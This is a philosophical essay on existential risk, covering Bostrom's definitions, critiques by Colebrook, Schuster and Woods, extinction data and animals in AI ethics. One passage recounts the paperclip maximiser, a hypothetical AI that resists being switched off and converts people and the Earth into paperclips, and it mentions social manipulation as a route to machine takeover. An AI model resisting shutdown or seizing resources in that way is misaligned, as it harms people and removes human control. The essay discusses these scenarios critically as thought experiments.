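Both of Bostrom's definitions of existential risk refer to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to the human species or life in general. Intelligent life from Earth would continue if people gradually redesigned their bodies until they could no longer breed with anyone born today, but it would end if a virus killed every human, even if the forests grew back. Even the great apes seem not to count, since Bostrom mentions them in 2013 only as relatives whose survival would make it more likely that intelligent life could evolve again.

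He looks beyond the species because biologists define species by tests such as interbreeding, and he sees no reason to think these tests track what people have reason to value. Torres notes that the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used a simpler definition, describing an existential risk as a threat to "our entire species", and that Bostrom himself sometimes writes of a danger to humankind. In The Good Robot interview, Schuster and Woods complain that writers in the field switch between intelligent life, humans and civilisation without settling how the three are related. The distinction makes no difference for most disasters, since a virus that killed everyone would end all three, but it matters when something might replace humans, because someone then has to say which of our traits a successor must have.

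Some transhumanists give a blunter answer than Bostrom. In an essay published by the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, the sociologist Steve Fuller raises the possibility that being human is only contingently tied to the body of *Homo sapiens*. He points out that Linnaeus named the species for the character of its mind, and suggests that such a mind might do better outside the body of an upright ape.

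### Colebrook on ability and extinction

The cultural theorist Claire Colebrook thinks this way of deciding what matters is dangerous in itself. Her *Lives worth living* (2018) argues that Bostrom's catastrophe scenarios define humanity by a concept of personhood that is separate from the human species. Personhood depends on having an ability, which for Bostrom is intelligence. The end of that ability counts as extinction, while the killing of a whole people counts as "merely" genocide, because others who have the ability remain.

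Colebrook then extends her argument from humanity to individual lives. People have abilities in different degrees, so if ability is what must survive, lives can be compared by how much of it they contain. Some lives then count as good and others as less worth having. Colebrook calls this "the logic of extinction", meaning that the theory treats some lives as dispensable before any disaster happens. As Schuster and Woods report in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, she adds that the theory leaves out the long record of violence by people who considered themselves more intelligent than their victims.

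To explain how such a ranking works, Colebrook borrows the term "master code" from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican novelist and philosopher. A master code is the basic opposition by which a society decides who is fully human. Wynter argues that medieval Christians divided people by spirit and flesh, and Renaissance humanists by reason and the lack of it. Later Europeans used a picture of evolution in which nature had selected some peoples and rejected others. Each time, a particular kind of European man stood for humanity as a whole. Wynter calls him "overrepresented Man", a term Vint mentions in *After the Human* when describing how colonialism and capitalism have privileged a select subset of humans. Woodard (2022), in *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life*, connects Wynter's work with genocide and extinction. He considers a narrow definition of the human, mistaken for a universal one, to be central to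 the disasters of European colonial history. For Colebrook, intelligence is the newest master code, which places some humans above others and will eventually place enhanced humans above everyone.

A person with a profound cognitive disability would score poorly on almost any intelligence test. If intelligence is what makes humanity worth saving, that person seems to add little to the case for saving it.

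Bostrom's texts support this charge less directly than Colebrook suggests. The simplified theory of value in his 2013 paper adds up lives regardless of how intelligent the people living them are. But he lets the value of a life vary with its quality, and he expects future lives to be better than today's, which are often "marred by disease, poverty, injustice, and various biological limitations". Disability advocates would object to that list. Much of what makes a disabled person's life hard comes from stairs, employers and other people's attitudes, and many disabled people rate their own lives as good. Someone who assumed otherwise and applied Bostrom's arithmetic would rank a future with fewer disabled people above one with more. But that ranking would come from a mistaken view of disabled people's welfare, which could be corrected within a theory that measured only welfare.

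Humanity's need for intelligence also doesn't imply that each person's worth depends on it. A country may need doctors to survive an epidemic, but that doesn't make a doctor's life worth more than a patient's. The same is true of a civilisation that needs some highly intelligent members to deflect an asteroid. Colebrook can answer that people tend to forget this distinction under pressure. If a shelter had room for only a thousand survivors, an organiser who cared about rebuilding would look for engineers first, and it would soon sound as if engineers were chosen because their lives were worth more.

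Philosophers who base moral standing on personhood usually treat it as a threshold, so that no person counts for more than another. The essay *Life of the mind persons and survival* defends equal concern, respect and protection for all persons, including any who belong to another species or are not biologically alive. But where the threshold requires self-consciousness or reasoning, some human beings fall below it, such as newborn babies and people with very severe dementia. Giving equal standing to every member of the human species would include them. Critical posthumanists can hardly accept this solution, since they deny that the human species is a class apart. They need some other basis for moral standing, such as the capacity to suffer or the relationships between people.

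Colebrook distrusts some of those alternatives as well. She argues that the idea of care, which Schuster and Woods take from Heidegger, contains an exclusion of its own, because Heidegger held that humans have a world to care about, animals are "poor in world" and stones have none. She proposes a standpoint outside humanism altogether, one that does not insist on the survival of the human or the posthuman. Schuster and Woods reject this. They say that everyone, Colebrook included, reasons with some calculation or some interest in persisting, and that durable institutions of justice have to weigh rights and obligations. Their point limits her argument, because if every standard of what matters contains a logic of extinction, then intelligence is no worse than care on that count, and the objection to Bostrom has to be that he chose a bad standard.

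### The history of the word

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, gives a historical reason to think intelligence is an especially bad choice. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he argues that the concept has carried political judgements from the start. English writers seldom used the word for a general, measurable mental capacity before the late nineteenth century. This sense spread through the work of Francis Galton and others who wanted to rank people and races, and the concept became central to eugenics. The older idea that reason entitles some people to rule goes back at least to Aristotle, who used it to justify the authority of masters over slaves and men over women. European colonisers later made similar claims about the peoples they conquered.

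In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Kanta Dihal examined a more recent form of the association in humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock photographs and films. They found that designers and artists mostly portray AI as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. A robot has no ancestry, so the choice needs explaining. They suggest that people raised in a culture that associates whiteness with intelligence, professionalism and power will make a machine white when they want it to seem to have any of these qualities. They also suggest that white machines which do all the servants' work let white audiences imagine a utopia from which people of colour have disappeared.

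This is evidence about the culture in which people talk about superintelligence, and it somewhat supports Wynter's idea of a code that passes for a neutral description. It doesn't show that Bostrom's concept is racial, because a definition could capture something real and still have an ugly history. Whether his definition captures something real depends on what he means by "intelligence".

### What Bostrom means by intelligence

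Schuster and Woods say that Bostrom "never really defines" intelligence, although he puts some stock in IQ tests. The claim is wrong as stated. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out how to reach a goal). He defines superintelligence separately, by performance, as any intellect that does far better than humans at cognitive tasks "in virtually all domains of interest". Fitch quotes this definition at the start of an interview with Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*. It doesn't require the intellect to be conscious or to work like a human mind.

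In The Good Robot interview, the same critics make a more careful claim, that Bostrom has no definition of intelligence beyond a limited, rationalistic one. That is fair, since prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning are what a critic of rationalism would expect to find on the list. The phrase "domains of interest" also leaves open whose interests determine the domains. A machine that surpassed everyone at physics, trade and war but couldn't comfort a child might or might not qualify as superintelligent, depending on who chose them.

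Their suspicion of IQ also has some merit. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, Bostrom counts cognitive ability at least two standard deviations above the current human maximum as one mark of a posthuman future. On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that would be at least 30 points above the cleverest person alive. But an IQ score measures how someone compares with a reference group of people, and there is nobody to compare with above the human maximum. Bostrom recognizes this in *Superintelligence*, where he imagines learning that an AI has an IQ of 6,455 and remarks that we would have no idea what it could do.

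Schuster and Woods also say that Bostrom leaves out other kinds of intelligence. In the book they give ecological, emotional and ethical intelligence as examples, and in the interview they mention artistic and social intelligence. Bostrom's writings only partly support this criticism. In a 1998 essay he defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human brains in practically every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". In a later essay on why he would like to become posthuman, he listed emotion beside health and cognition as a capacity worth extending, and included the appreciation of music and humour under cognition. In *Superintelligence*, however, social skill appears as "social manipulation", one of six abilities that might help a machine to take over the world.

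A con artist and a good nurse may be equally quick to notice that someone is frightened. Bostrom's definition covers their shared skill at reading people and predicting what they will do, but it leaves out the desire to help that makes the nurse good. When Schuster and Woods ask in the interview why superintelligence couldn't mean caring for the planet and for each other, they are asking him to include that desire.

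Other accounts of intelligence would change what counts as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* treats the history of intelligence on Earth as the same thing as the history of life. If that is right, "intelligent" adds nothing to the phrase, and the death of all humans would leave most of the Earth's intelligence in place. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Schuster and Woods cite, argued by contrast that a computer could never have general intelligence unless it had a sense of being in a world and of which possibilities mattered there. Computer programs without bodies have since learned to do much that his arguments seemed to rule out, such as conversing on almost any subject. Even if he was right about understanding in the full sense, a machine could be dangerous without it, because Bostrom's worry is about what the machine can do.

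### A formula for intelligence

Bostrom's definition is informal, but Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter put a similar idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and took the common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is:

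Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- **π** is the agent, described by a rule that gives its next action for any history of what it has seen and done.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
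- **V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>** is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- **2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>** is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)**, the sum over all the environments, is the agent's intelligence.

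To see how the weights work, suppose that one environment takes 2 bits to describe and therefore has a weight of 1/4, while another takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.225 + 0.003, or about 0.228. An agent that earns 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.125 + 0.028, or about 0.153. The first agent counts as more intelligent, although it almost completely fails in the complex environment. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Complex environments still matter because there are so many of them.

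The formula measures general competence at getting reward. Social skill counts wherever cooperation from other agents increases the reward. Kindness doesn't count unless it is rewarded, and neither do consciousness, a body or the time and computing power the agent uses. Above all, the formula doesn't measure whether the rewards are for anything good. An agent rewarded for curing malaria could score the same as one rewarded for spreading it.

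Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. The length of that program also depends on the programming language or, more precisely, the reference machine that runs it. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the choice of machine can change an agent's score so drastically that they called the measure subjective. Critics of intelligence testing have long said that whoever picks the test decides who looks clever, and a version of that problem arises here even though the definition doesn't involve people.

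### The paperclip maximiser

These definitions deliberately leave out goodness, and the best reply to Colebrook starts from that omission. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so knowing an agent's position on one doesn't tell you its position on the other. According to the notes in *Book Summaries*, the philosopher Nick Land regards the thesis as the foundation of all argument about existential risk from AI.

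Bostrom's illustration is the paperclip maximiser. As Ough recounts it, somebody gives a powerful AI that can improve itself the task of improving a paperclip factory's output. The AI does not hate people, but they are made of usable matter and might try to switch it off, so it converts them, the Earth and eventually large parts of space into paperclips and the means of making them. Schuster and Woods call the scenario a capitalist fever dream and ask who would program such a machine. Bostrom's point is that nobody would do so deliberately. The paperclips stand for any goal that sounds harmless but omits most of what people care about.

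Bostrom regards the victory of a paperclip maximiser as an existential catastrophe, even though the machine is superintelligent by his definition, comes from Earth and might last for billions of years. Intelligence alone is therefore not what he wants to preserve. His 2002 definition of existential risk fits this case awkwardly, because such a machine might itself count as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would then not have been annihilated. In 2013 he requires a potential for "desirable" development, which paperclips don't supply, and says that intelligence may be necessary for realising that potential but "is not sufficient". He also counts it as a catastrophe if unconscious machines replace biological minds, since their civilisation might be rich and extremely capable but nobody would be there to enjoy it.

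This defeats the claim that intelligence is Bostrom's highest value. It also gives him an answer to the request for an ethical kind of superintelligence. If "intelligent" already meant caring, a superintelligent machine would care about people by definition, and engineers might feel safe without reason. The narrow definition leaves open what goals a capable machine will have. A critic can still call caring a form of wisdom and say that wisdom is worth more than intelligence, but Bostrom doesn't need to deny that.

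The reply depends on the orthogonality thesis, which some philosophers reject. Land argues that an intelligence devoted to its own improvement would out-compete any that served an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. Even if he is right, the winner need not be friendly to humans. A moral realist might say that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good and be moved by it. Bostrom answers that by intelligence his thesis means skill, and that a being could lack something full rationality requires and still be extremely good at getting what it wants. Many clever people have also done things they knew were wrong.

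### What remains of the objection

Bostrom's 2013 remark that intelligence "may be" necessary for realising future potential still supports part of Colebrook's case. Under his definition, the premature end of intelligent life is always an existential catastrophe, even if the outcome is relatively benign on some theories of value. A world full of other animals but without people therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, although Bostrom adds that the label alone doesn't make an outcome bad all things considered. The definition classifies whole futures and doesn't entail that a creature's pain matters less because the creature is less intelligent. *Endgame Philosophy* grants that Bostrom has at least a basic concern to reduce suffering across species. But he still uses intelligence to identify the kind of life that has a future to lose.

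He could have used a measure other than intelligence. *‘Humanity’* argues that what we mean by the word depends on what we value in human beings, and it finds other candidates in the literature. The philosopher Johann Frick describes a scenario in which the human species survives but much of "humanity" is lost, apparently because people have lost their connection to past and future generations. Ord writes that humanity is more remarkable than any individual human, and he emphasises people's ability to cooperate. Both views require minds of some sophistication, but neither suggests that more intelligence would mean more of what matters. A person with a cognitive disability can belong to a family or keep up a tradition as fully as anyone else.

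Transhumanists also give intelligence a special place among the traits they want to enhance, because cleverer people or machines could presumably solve other problems faster. The argument works only if the people who gain the extra ability use it well, and by the orthogonality thesis nothing guarantees that they will. Those who warn against assuming good motives in clever machines should be equally wary of assuming them in enhanced humans. Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers includes "dysgenic pressures", the worry that average intelligence might decline because less intelligent people have more children, an idea with obvious roots in eugenics. Here he treats the intelligence of ordinary people as a matter of humanity's safety, and Colebrook's charge fits this passage better than it fits his definition.

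### Superintelligence as goal and danger

In The Good Robot interview, Schuster and Woods find it ironic that Bostrom's ideal future contains minds far beyond ours while one of his worst fears is that such a mind will destroy us, which makes superintelligence "both the goal and the problem". Cave has suggested that people who think of themselves as the most intelligent beings around naturally dread the arrival of something cleverer, because Western thinkers have taught for more than two thousand years that the more intelligent are entitled to rule the less intelligent. This may well explain part of the fear's appeal, but Bostrom's argument doesn't need the premise about entitlement, since a machine with no right to rule could still take control.

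Bostrom can consistently hope for a superintelligence with good goals and fear one with bad goals without changing his view of intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis separates capability from goals. But his position then depends entirely on what "good" means, and his definition gives very little indication of which goals are good beyond the word "desirable".

The irony is also practical, because anyone who tries to build a good superintelligence may produce a bad one. Schuster and Woods report that Bostrom finds superintelligence too promising not to develop, despite the risks. They quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

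In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends taking the risk of building superintelligence by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A state risk lasts as long as a situation does. Nuclear war, for example, remains a danger while countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin every year. Over 500 years, the chance of ruin would be about 39 per cent. If building a superintelligence carried a one-off 10 per cent risk of ruin but then ended the yearly risk, building it would be safer over that period.

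On the same figures, a delay could be worthwhile. The yearly risk would add up to about 1 per cent over ten years, so if ten more years of research cut the one-off risk from 10 per cent to 5, humanity should wait. The comparison also assumes that only superintelligence can lower the yearly risk. Schuster and Woods would dispute that, since they expect care, cooperation and shared institutions to make catastrophes rarer and easier to survive. If they are right, the case for taking the step depends much more on how good a posthuman future would be.

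## Animal extinction and the value of human survival

Colebrook, Schuster and Woods distrust intelligence as the measure of what must survive, partly because it excludes almost all living things. In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods write that all the disasters on Bostrom's 2002 list are disasters for humans, and that he says nothing about the extinction of other animals. As far as they can tell, nobody else in existential-risk research has applied the field's analysis to animals or studied what past extinctions could teach us about human extinction. In the interview with The Good Robot, Schuster adds that the loss of animals makes human life more dangerous.

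They rely on Winona LaDuke to link the loss of species to the destruction of peoples. She writes that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have disappeared from the western hemisphere and that another disappears from the Amazon every year. She sees "a direct relationship between the loss of cultural diversity and the loss of biodiversity". The near-extermination of the American bison fits her claim well. Hunters reduced the herds from tens of millions to a few hundred animals by the late 1880s, and some army officers welcomed the slaughter because the Plains nations lived on bison.

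In the interview, Schuster gives a stronger version of LaDuke's argument, that every animal extinction also involves some human oppression or violence. The moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, are a counterexample, because Polynesian settlers hunted them to extinction centuries before Europeans arrived. LaDuke herself says only that the two losses are related, which is consistent with such exceptions.

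Schuster and Woods turn to Deborah Bird Rose, an anthropologist who worked with Aboriginal communities in Australia, for a positive alternative. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* quotes her definition of "ecological existentialism" from *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011). Earlier existentialists began with an individual who finds no purpose laid down in advance. Rose agrees that there is no such purpose (there is "no telos, no deus ex machina to rescue us") but denies that anyone faces its absence alone, because living things become what they are through one another. If she is right, an extinction removes some of the relations that make the remaining creatures, including humans, what they are. That is a reason to care about species whether or not they are clever or useful, though it gives little help in choosing between two species when only one can be saved.

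### How fast species are disappearing

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. According to TSN's *Земля приближается к массовому вымиранию*, a news report on a recent update, the list covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 (28 per cent) are threatened. The share varies by group, from 11 per cent of birds and 26 per cent of mammals to 41 per cent of amphibians and 71 per cent of cycads, an ancient group of palm-like plants.

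In 2019 the list had 28,338 threatened species out of 105,732, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019). The number of threatened species has since risen by nearly 80 per cent, mainly because assessors have looked at about 74,000 more species. The threatened share was already 27 per cent in 2019. The familiar figure of a million species at risk comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, which extrapolated to species that nobody has assessed.

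A species' extinction risk category can rise or fall. In *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026), the IUCN projects that sea-ice loss will halve the emperor penguin population by the 2080s. The sei whale and the Arabian oryx have moved to safer categories, according to Euronews' *La ballena sei y el orix árabe salen del peligro de extinción* (2026).

Biologists disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether current species losses amount to a sixth mass extinction. In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, the evolutionary ecologist John Wiens points out that at least 75 per cent of species vanished in each of the five earlier ones. In October 2025 he and Kristen Saban published an analysis of 912 documented extinctions over the past 500 years. According to Butler Nature's *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us* (2025), they found that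 losses surged through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then slowed for vertebrates, arthropods and plants. Many of the extinct species were island animals, and the most common cause was introduced species such as rats. Saban and Wiens warn against using these past extinctions to predict future ones, because most species alive today live on continents, where the main threat is habitat loss.

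Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued in 2023 that whole genera of land vertebrates were vanishing, and they stand by that claim. In a CNN report carried by KVIA, they say the Earth is losing species and genera faster than at any other time in the last million years. Wiens and Saban reply that land vertebrates and their relatives make up only about 2 per cent of species.

The two camps are partly measuring different things. Ceballos and Ehrlich compare rates, and the rate is plainly high, as it is for birds, which people have watched closely. Biologists have often assumed a natural background rate of one extinction per million species per year. At that rate, the 11,185 bird species in the IUCN's count, reported in NDTV's *New IUCN Red List reveals 48,646 species now at risk of extinction*, would have five or six extinctions in 500 years. People have recorded about 160, nearly thirty times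 as many. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) argue in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* that the true background rate is about a tenth of the usual figure, which would make the present rate for birds nearly 300 times the natural one.

Wiens and Saban look instead at the total loss. If every threatened species on the Red List died out tomorrow, 28 per cent of assessed species would be lost, far below 75 per cent. A high extinction rate would bring the loss to 75 per cent if it lasted long enough, so the dispute is about how far the rate can be extrapolated. It is also about politics. Robert Cowie of the University of Hawaii, quoted in The Spectator (2025), says that playing down the sixth extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen". Saban worries about exaggerating it. If people hear that an asteroid is hitting the Earth, she says in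 SciTechDaily, "the problem becomes insurmountable".

A count of completed extinctions also omits most of the losses that occur before the last animal dies. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) lists falling abundance and the spread of the same few species everywhere as losses that continue while outright extinctions slow. The IUCN estimates that 61 per cent of bird species are declining. Schuster and Woods similarly object that Bostrom's threshold reserves a category for final, total loss and gives little weight to the damage that precedes it.

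### Extinction records and human risk

One part of the charge against the field was already out of date when *Calamity Theory* appeared. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall had used the fossil record to assess how likely natural causes are to wipe out humanity in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Toby Ord is one of the writers Schuster and Woods criticise most.

Nobody can observe the rate at which *Homo sapiens* goes extinct, and a list of known hazards might omit something. The paper therefore works backwards from the fact that humans are still here. It assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups fairly well. The probability of surviving at least *t* years is then:

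P(T ≥ t) = e<sup>−μt</sup>

A high extinction rate makes long survival very unlikely. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate, μ, were 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be one in a million. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, it would be one in ten. Longer survival records put tighter upper limits on the extinction rate.

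| Track record | Yearly risk at which survival this long has a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk at which it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These odds measure how well each rate explains the survival record, not how likely the rate is to be correct, which also depends on what one believed beforehand.

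Humanity's long survival might reflect luck, since only a species that has lasted can date its own fossils. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors test this by adding a step, such as the development of language or science, that humans had to reach before anyone could study the question. If that step can happen by chance at any time, survivorship bias is small, because a lucky species in a dangerous world would usually reach the step early and see only a short past. Their limits on extinction risk then shift by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science had to take almost exactly 200,000 years. They find this implausible, since some human groups were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before others.

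Evidence from other species is consistent with the limit of 1 in 14,000 per year. One high estimate for mammals is well below it, at 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Species in the human family lasted a median of about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. Even a generous count of 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years averages about one every 30 million years.

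The result covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. Nuclear weapons are too new for the record to be evidence about their risk, and modern travel could spread a natural disease much further than before. The paper concludes that human-made risks probably exceed natural ones. It barely addresses Schuster and Woods's subject beyond remarking that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction.

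Existential-risk researchers have studied the extinction of other species, but as evidence about how safe humans are, so the moral complaint stands. Concern for human survival also doesn't automatically protect other species. Kareiva and Carranza, reviewing the literature in 2018, noted growing scepticism that biodiversity loss threatens humanity's existence, although it can do people great harm. If they are right, the case for saving a species such as the emperor penguin has to rest on the species itself rather than on human survival.

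### Sentient animals and species

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which Bostrom helped to write, advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including humans, non-human animals and future artificial minds. This is far more than most political manifestos promise animals. But the Declaration never mentions species or ecosystems, and it lists "our confinement to planet Earth" among the limits to overcome.

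The omission follows from the theory. According to an essay on Singularity Weblog, antispeciesists hold that equally strong interests count equally, whoever has them, not that all species have equal value. A pig's pain therefore matters as much as similar pain in a toddler who cannot yet talk. A species itself has no interests and feels nothing, so the last member of a rare frog species counts for as much as any other frog with the same capacity to suffer, and an orchid species matters only through the creatures that use or enjoy it.

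Schuster and Woods call for solidarity with animals and with the environment as if the two went together, but in conservation work they can conflict. Removing invasive species is one of the most effective ways to prevent extinctions, and on islands this often means poisoning thousands of rats so that a few hundred seabirds can breed. A conservationist sees the rats as a threat to something irreplaceable. Someone who counts only suffering has to weigh the rats' painful deaths against the suffering of the birds and chicks they would have eaten, and may well decide against the poison.

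David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, takes the concern for individuals furthest. His *The Fate of the Meat World* quotes the Declaration and sets out obstacles to the well-being of all sentient life, beginning with physical pain. He has long argued that people should end factory farming and eventually use genetic engineering to remove suffering from wild animals, including the suffering that predators cause. Rose would disagree with him that something has gone wrong when a lion eats a zebra.

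Hauskeller, in *Animals in Transhumanism*, objects to proposals of this kind, especially "uplift", the idea of enhancing animals' minds until they live more like us. He argues that uplift aims at "the destruction of the animal as an animal", because it denies the creature the freedom to live as the kind of thing it is. The Transhumanist Bill of Rights, a separate document by the transhumanist politician Zoltan Istvan, gives his objection some support. BioEdge reports that its list of rights-holders includes animals that people have enhanced until they can think intelligently, so an ordinary chimpanzee would apparently have to be changed to qualify. The Declaration sets no such condition. Hauskeller's objection is also weaker against a programme that only reduces pain, since curing a fox of mange does not change what kind of animal it is, but it is serious if the programme would stop the fox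 from hunting.

### Animals and AI alignment

Bostrom and others want AI systems to share human values. Schuster and Woods remark that they seem to prioritize this over any alignment between humans and animals, and Schuster says in the interview that no consistent alignment of that kind exists. Taken literally, the comparison is loose, because engineers use "alignment" to mean getting a system they have built to do what people intend, and animals did not design humans.

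People who warn about AI compare humanity's position to that of endangered animals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that our fate could depend on a machine in the same way. Loggers can destroy the gorillas' forest without hating gorillas. Animal extinction is therefore one of the clearest examples of the harm that powerful agents can do through indifference, but a writer can use the example without asking what humans should do about the gorillas.

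The philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse point out in *AI Ethics: The Case for Including Animals* (2022) that AI already affects animals, for example through self-driving cars and systems that monitor factory farms, although people who write about AI ethics rarely mention animals.

Researchers have since begun to test language models. Kanepajs and colleagues built AnimalHarmBench (2025), which combines 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations to make 2,500 questions, and adds 1,850 questions taken from the titles of Reddit posts. Other language models judge whether each answer would make harm to animals more or less likely. Scores differed markedly between models and between kinds of animal. The benchmark measures the advice a model gives. The judging models may overlook the same things as the models they assess.

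In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė and colleagues tested AI models with 1,003 items about statements that discriminate against animals. The models usually recognised such statements but seldom condemned them. They often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. When asked whom to save, they tended to choose one human over several animals, but they tended to choose an animal over a human if the researchers described the animal as more capable. This is the kind of ranking by ability that Colebrook fears, and it shows that removing a bias in favour of humans can leave a bias in favour of more capable beings.

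Some AI researchers think a machine needs no separate instruction to care about animals. Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that many people already want animals to do well, so a machine that served human preferences would take animals' welfare into account, and with more foresight than people usually show. He also thought it hard to justify building a machine that cared more about animals than humans themselves do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal would have the machine follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Under both proposals, how animals fare depends on how much humans care about them, or would care on reflection. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them raised on factory farms, so a machine that faithfully served present preferences might run those farms better. Yudkowsky's proposal offers animals more hope if reflection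 would change people's minds.

### Whether humans should survive

If humans do so much damage to other living things, a critic might ask why human survival should be the goal at all. Critics of existential-risk thought give very different answers.

Colebrook doubts that survival is good in itself. In *Death of the PostHuman* (2014), the first of two volumes of essays on extinction, she distinguishes three senses of extinction: a sixth great extinction that may include us, the extinction of other species by humans, and "self-extinction", the capacity of humans to destroy whatever makes them human. She thinks writers who worry only that humanity may end avoid asking what it has been doing in the meantime. In *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* (2023), she argues that the "world" saved by the heroes of films about the end of the world is usually an affluent Western way of life, and that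 the films present sacrificing other people for it as acceptable.

Her suspicion is useful whenever someone says that "we" must survive by any means. But doubting that survival is good in itself doesn't mean thinking it is bad. Most of what people value, including the justice that critics ask for, requires somebody to be alive. A person could want humanity to continue for that reason without accepting every means of ensuring it.

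In *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher at Anglia Ruskin University, welcomes human extinction and proposes that people bring it about by no longer having children. She also advocates veganism and care for the humans and animals already alive, and she doesn't propose killing anyone. In her view, humans have treated the rest of life as material for their own use for so long that managing it more kindly wouldn't change the underlying relationship, so the decent course is to withdraw.

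MacCormack's proposal that humans stop reproducing takes the interests of animals more seriously than most philosophy does, and critical posthumanists who deny humans any special rank would find it hard to dismiss. If they also accepted that humans do far more harm than good, they would need a reason to want more humans. But the proposal would also harm people. The last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it, and most people who want children would have to go without. It is unlikely that everyone would do so freely, and if they did not, the plan would either fail or need force, which MacCormack rejects.

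Whether human extinction would benefit animals is also uncertain. Factory farming would end, which would be an enormous gain, but wild animals would go on starving and eating one another, and nobody would be left to repair earlier damage or prevent natural disasters. The Arabian oryx survives because people bred it in captivity after hunters had wiped it out in the wild. If humans can both destroy and save species, there is a case for changing what they do before concluding that they should disappear.

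Schuster and Woods take this middle position. Unlike MacCormack, they want humans to continue, but they do not see a need, as Bostrom does, for humans to continue for as long as physically possible. They think a sensible view of life has to include the knowledge that it will end. They want people to share the planet, with its burdens and benefits, and insist that no single way of existing can "own" it. They look for better practices of "living and dying together" without salvation or apocalypse at the end.

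### The death of the Sun

Schuster and Woods discuss two philosophers who thought that this knowledge undermines far more than Bostrom's plans. In several billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and then shrink to a white dwarf. Jean-François Lyotard's *The Inhuman* considers this in a dialogue between two voices, "He" and "She". "He" argues that an ordinary death happens within human life, since other people survive to mourn and make sense of it, but no one will be left to do so after the Sun dies. "He" concludes that wars, political arguments and even passions are "dead already", and that solar death is "the sole serious question facing humanity today". Schuster and Woods note that "He" is exaggerating, and Lyotard was suspicious of the idea that thought could escape by leaving the body behind.

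Ray Brassier makes a more systematic argument in *Nihil Unbound* (2007). He attacks the view, common in philosophy after Kant and Heidegger, that we can speak of the world only as it appears to some mind. Quentin Meillassoux had objected that science describes events from before life existed, which nobody experienced. Brassier applies the same reasoning to the future. There will be a time after all minds, so the world's existence cannot depend on them. Moving to another star would only delay this, because the expansion of the universe will eventually tear matter apart. He concludes that extinction has already cancelled the bond between being and meaning, and that awareness of death cannot be the source of purpose that existentialists take it to be.

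Schuster and Woods reply first that the science is less settled than Brassier suggests. He relies on two scientific references, and cosmologists such as Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok have proposed models in which the universe has no single beginning or end. Brassier is also careless with the numbers. He dates the end of matter to "one trillion, trillion, trillion" years from now, which is 10<sup>36</sup>, but writes it as 10<sup>1728</sup>, apparently because he multiplied the exponents (12 × 12 × 12) when he should have added them. But this reply does little to weaken his argument, because the fate of the Sun is not in serious doubt, and a universe that began again would not help the people destroyed in the previous cycle.

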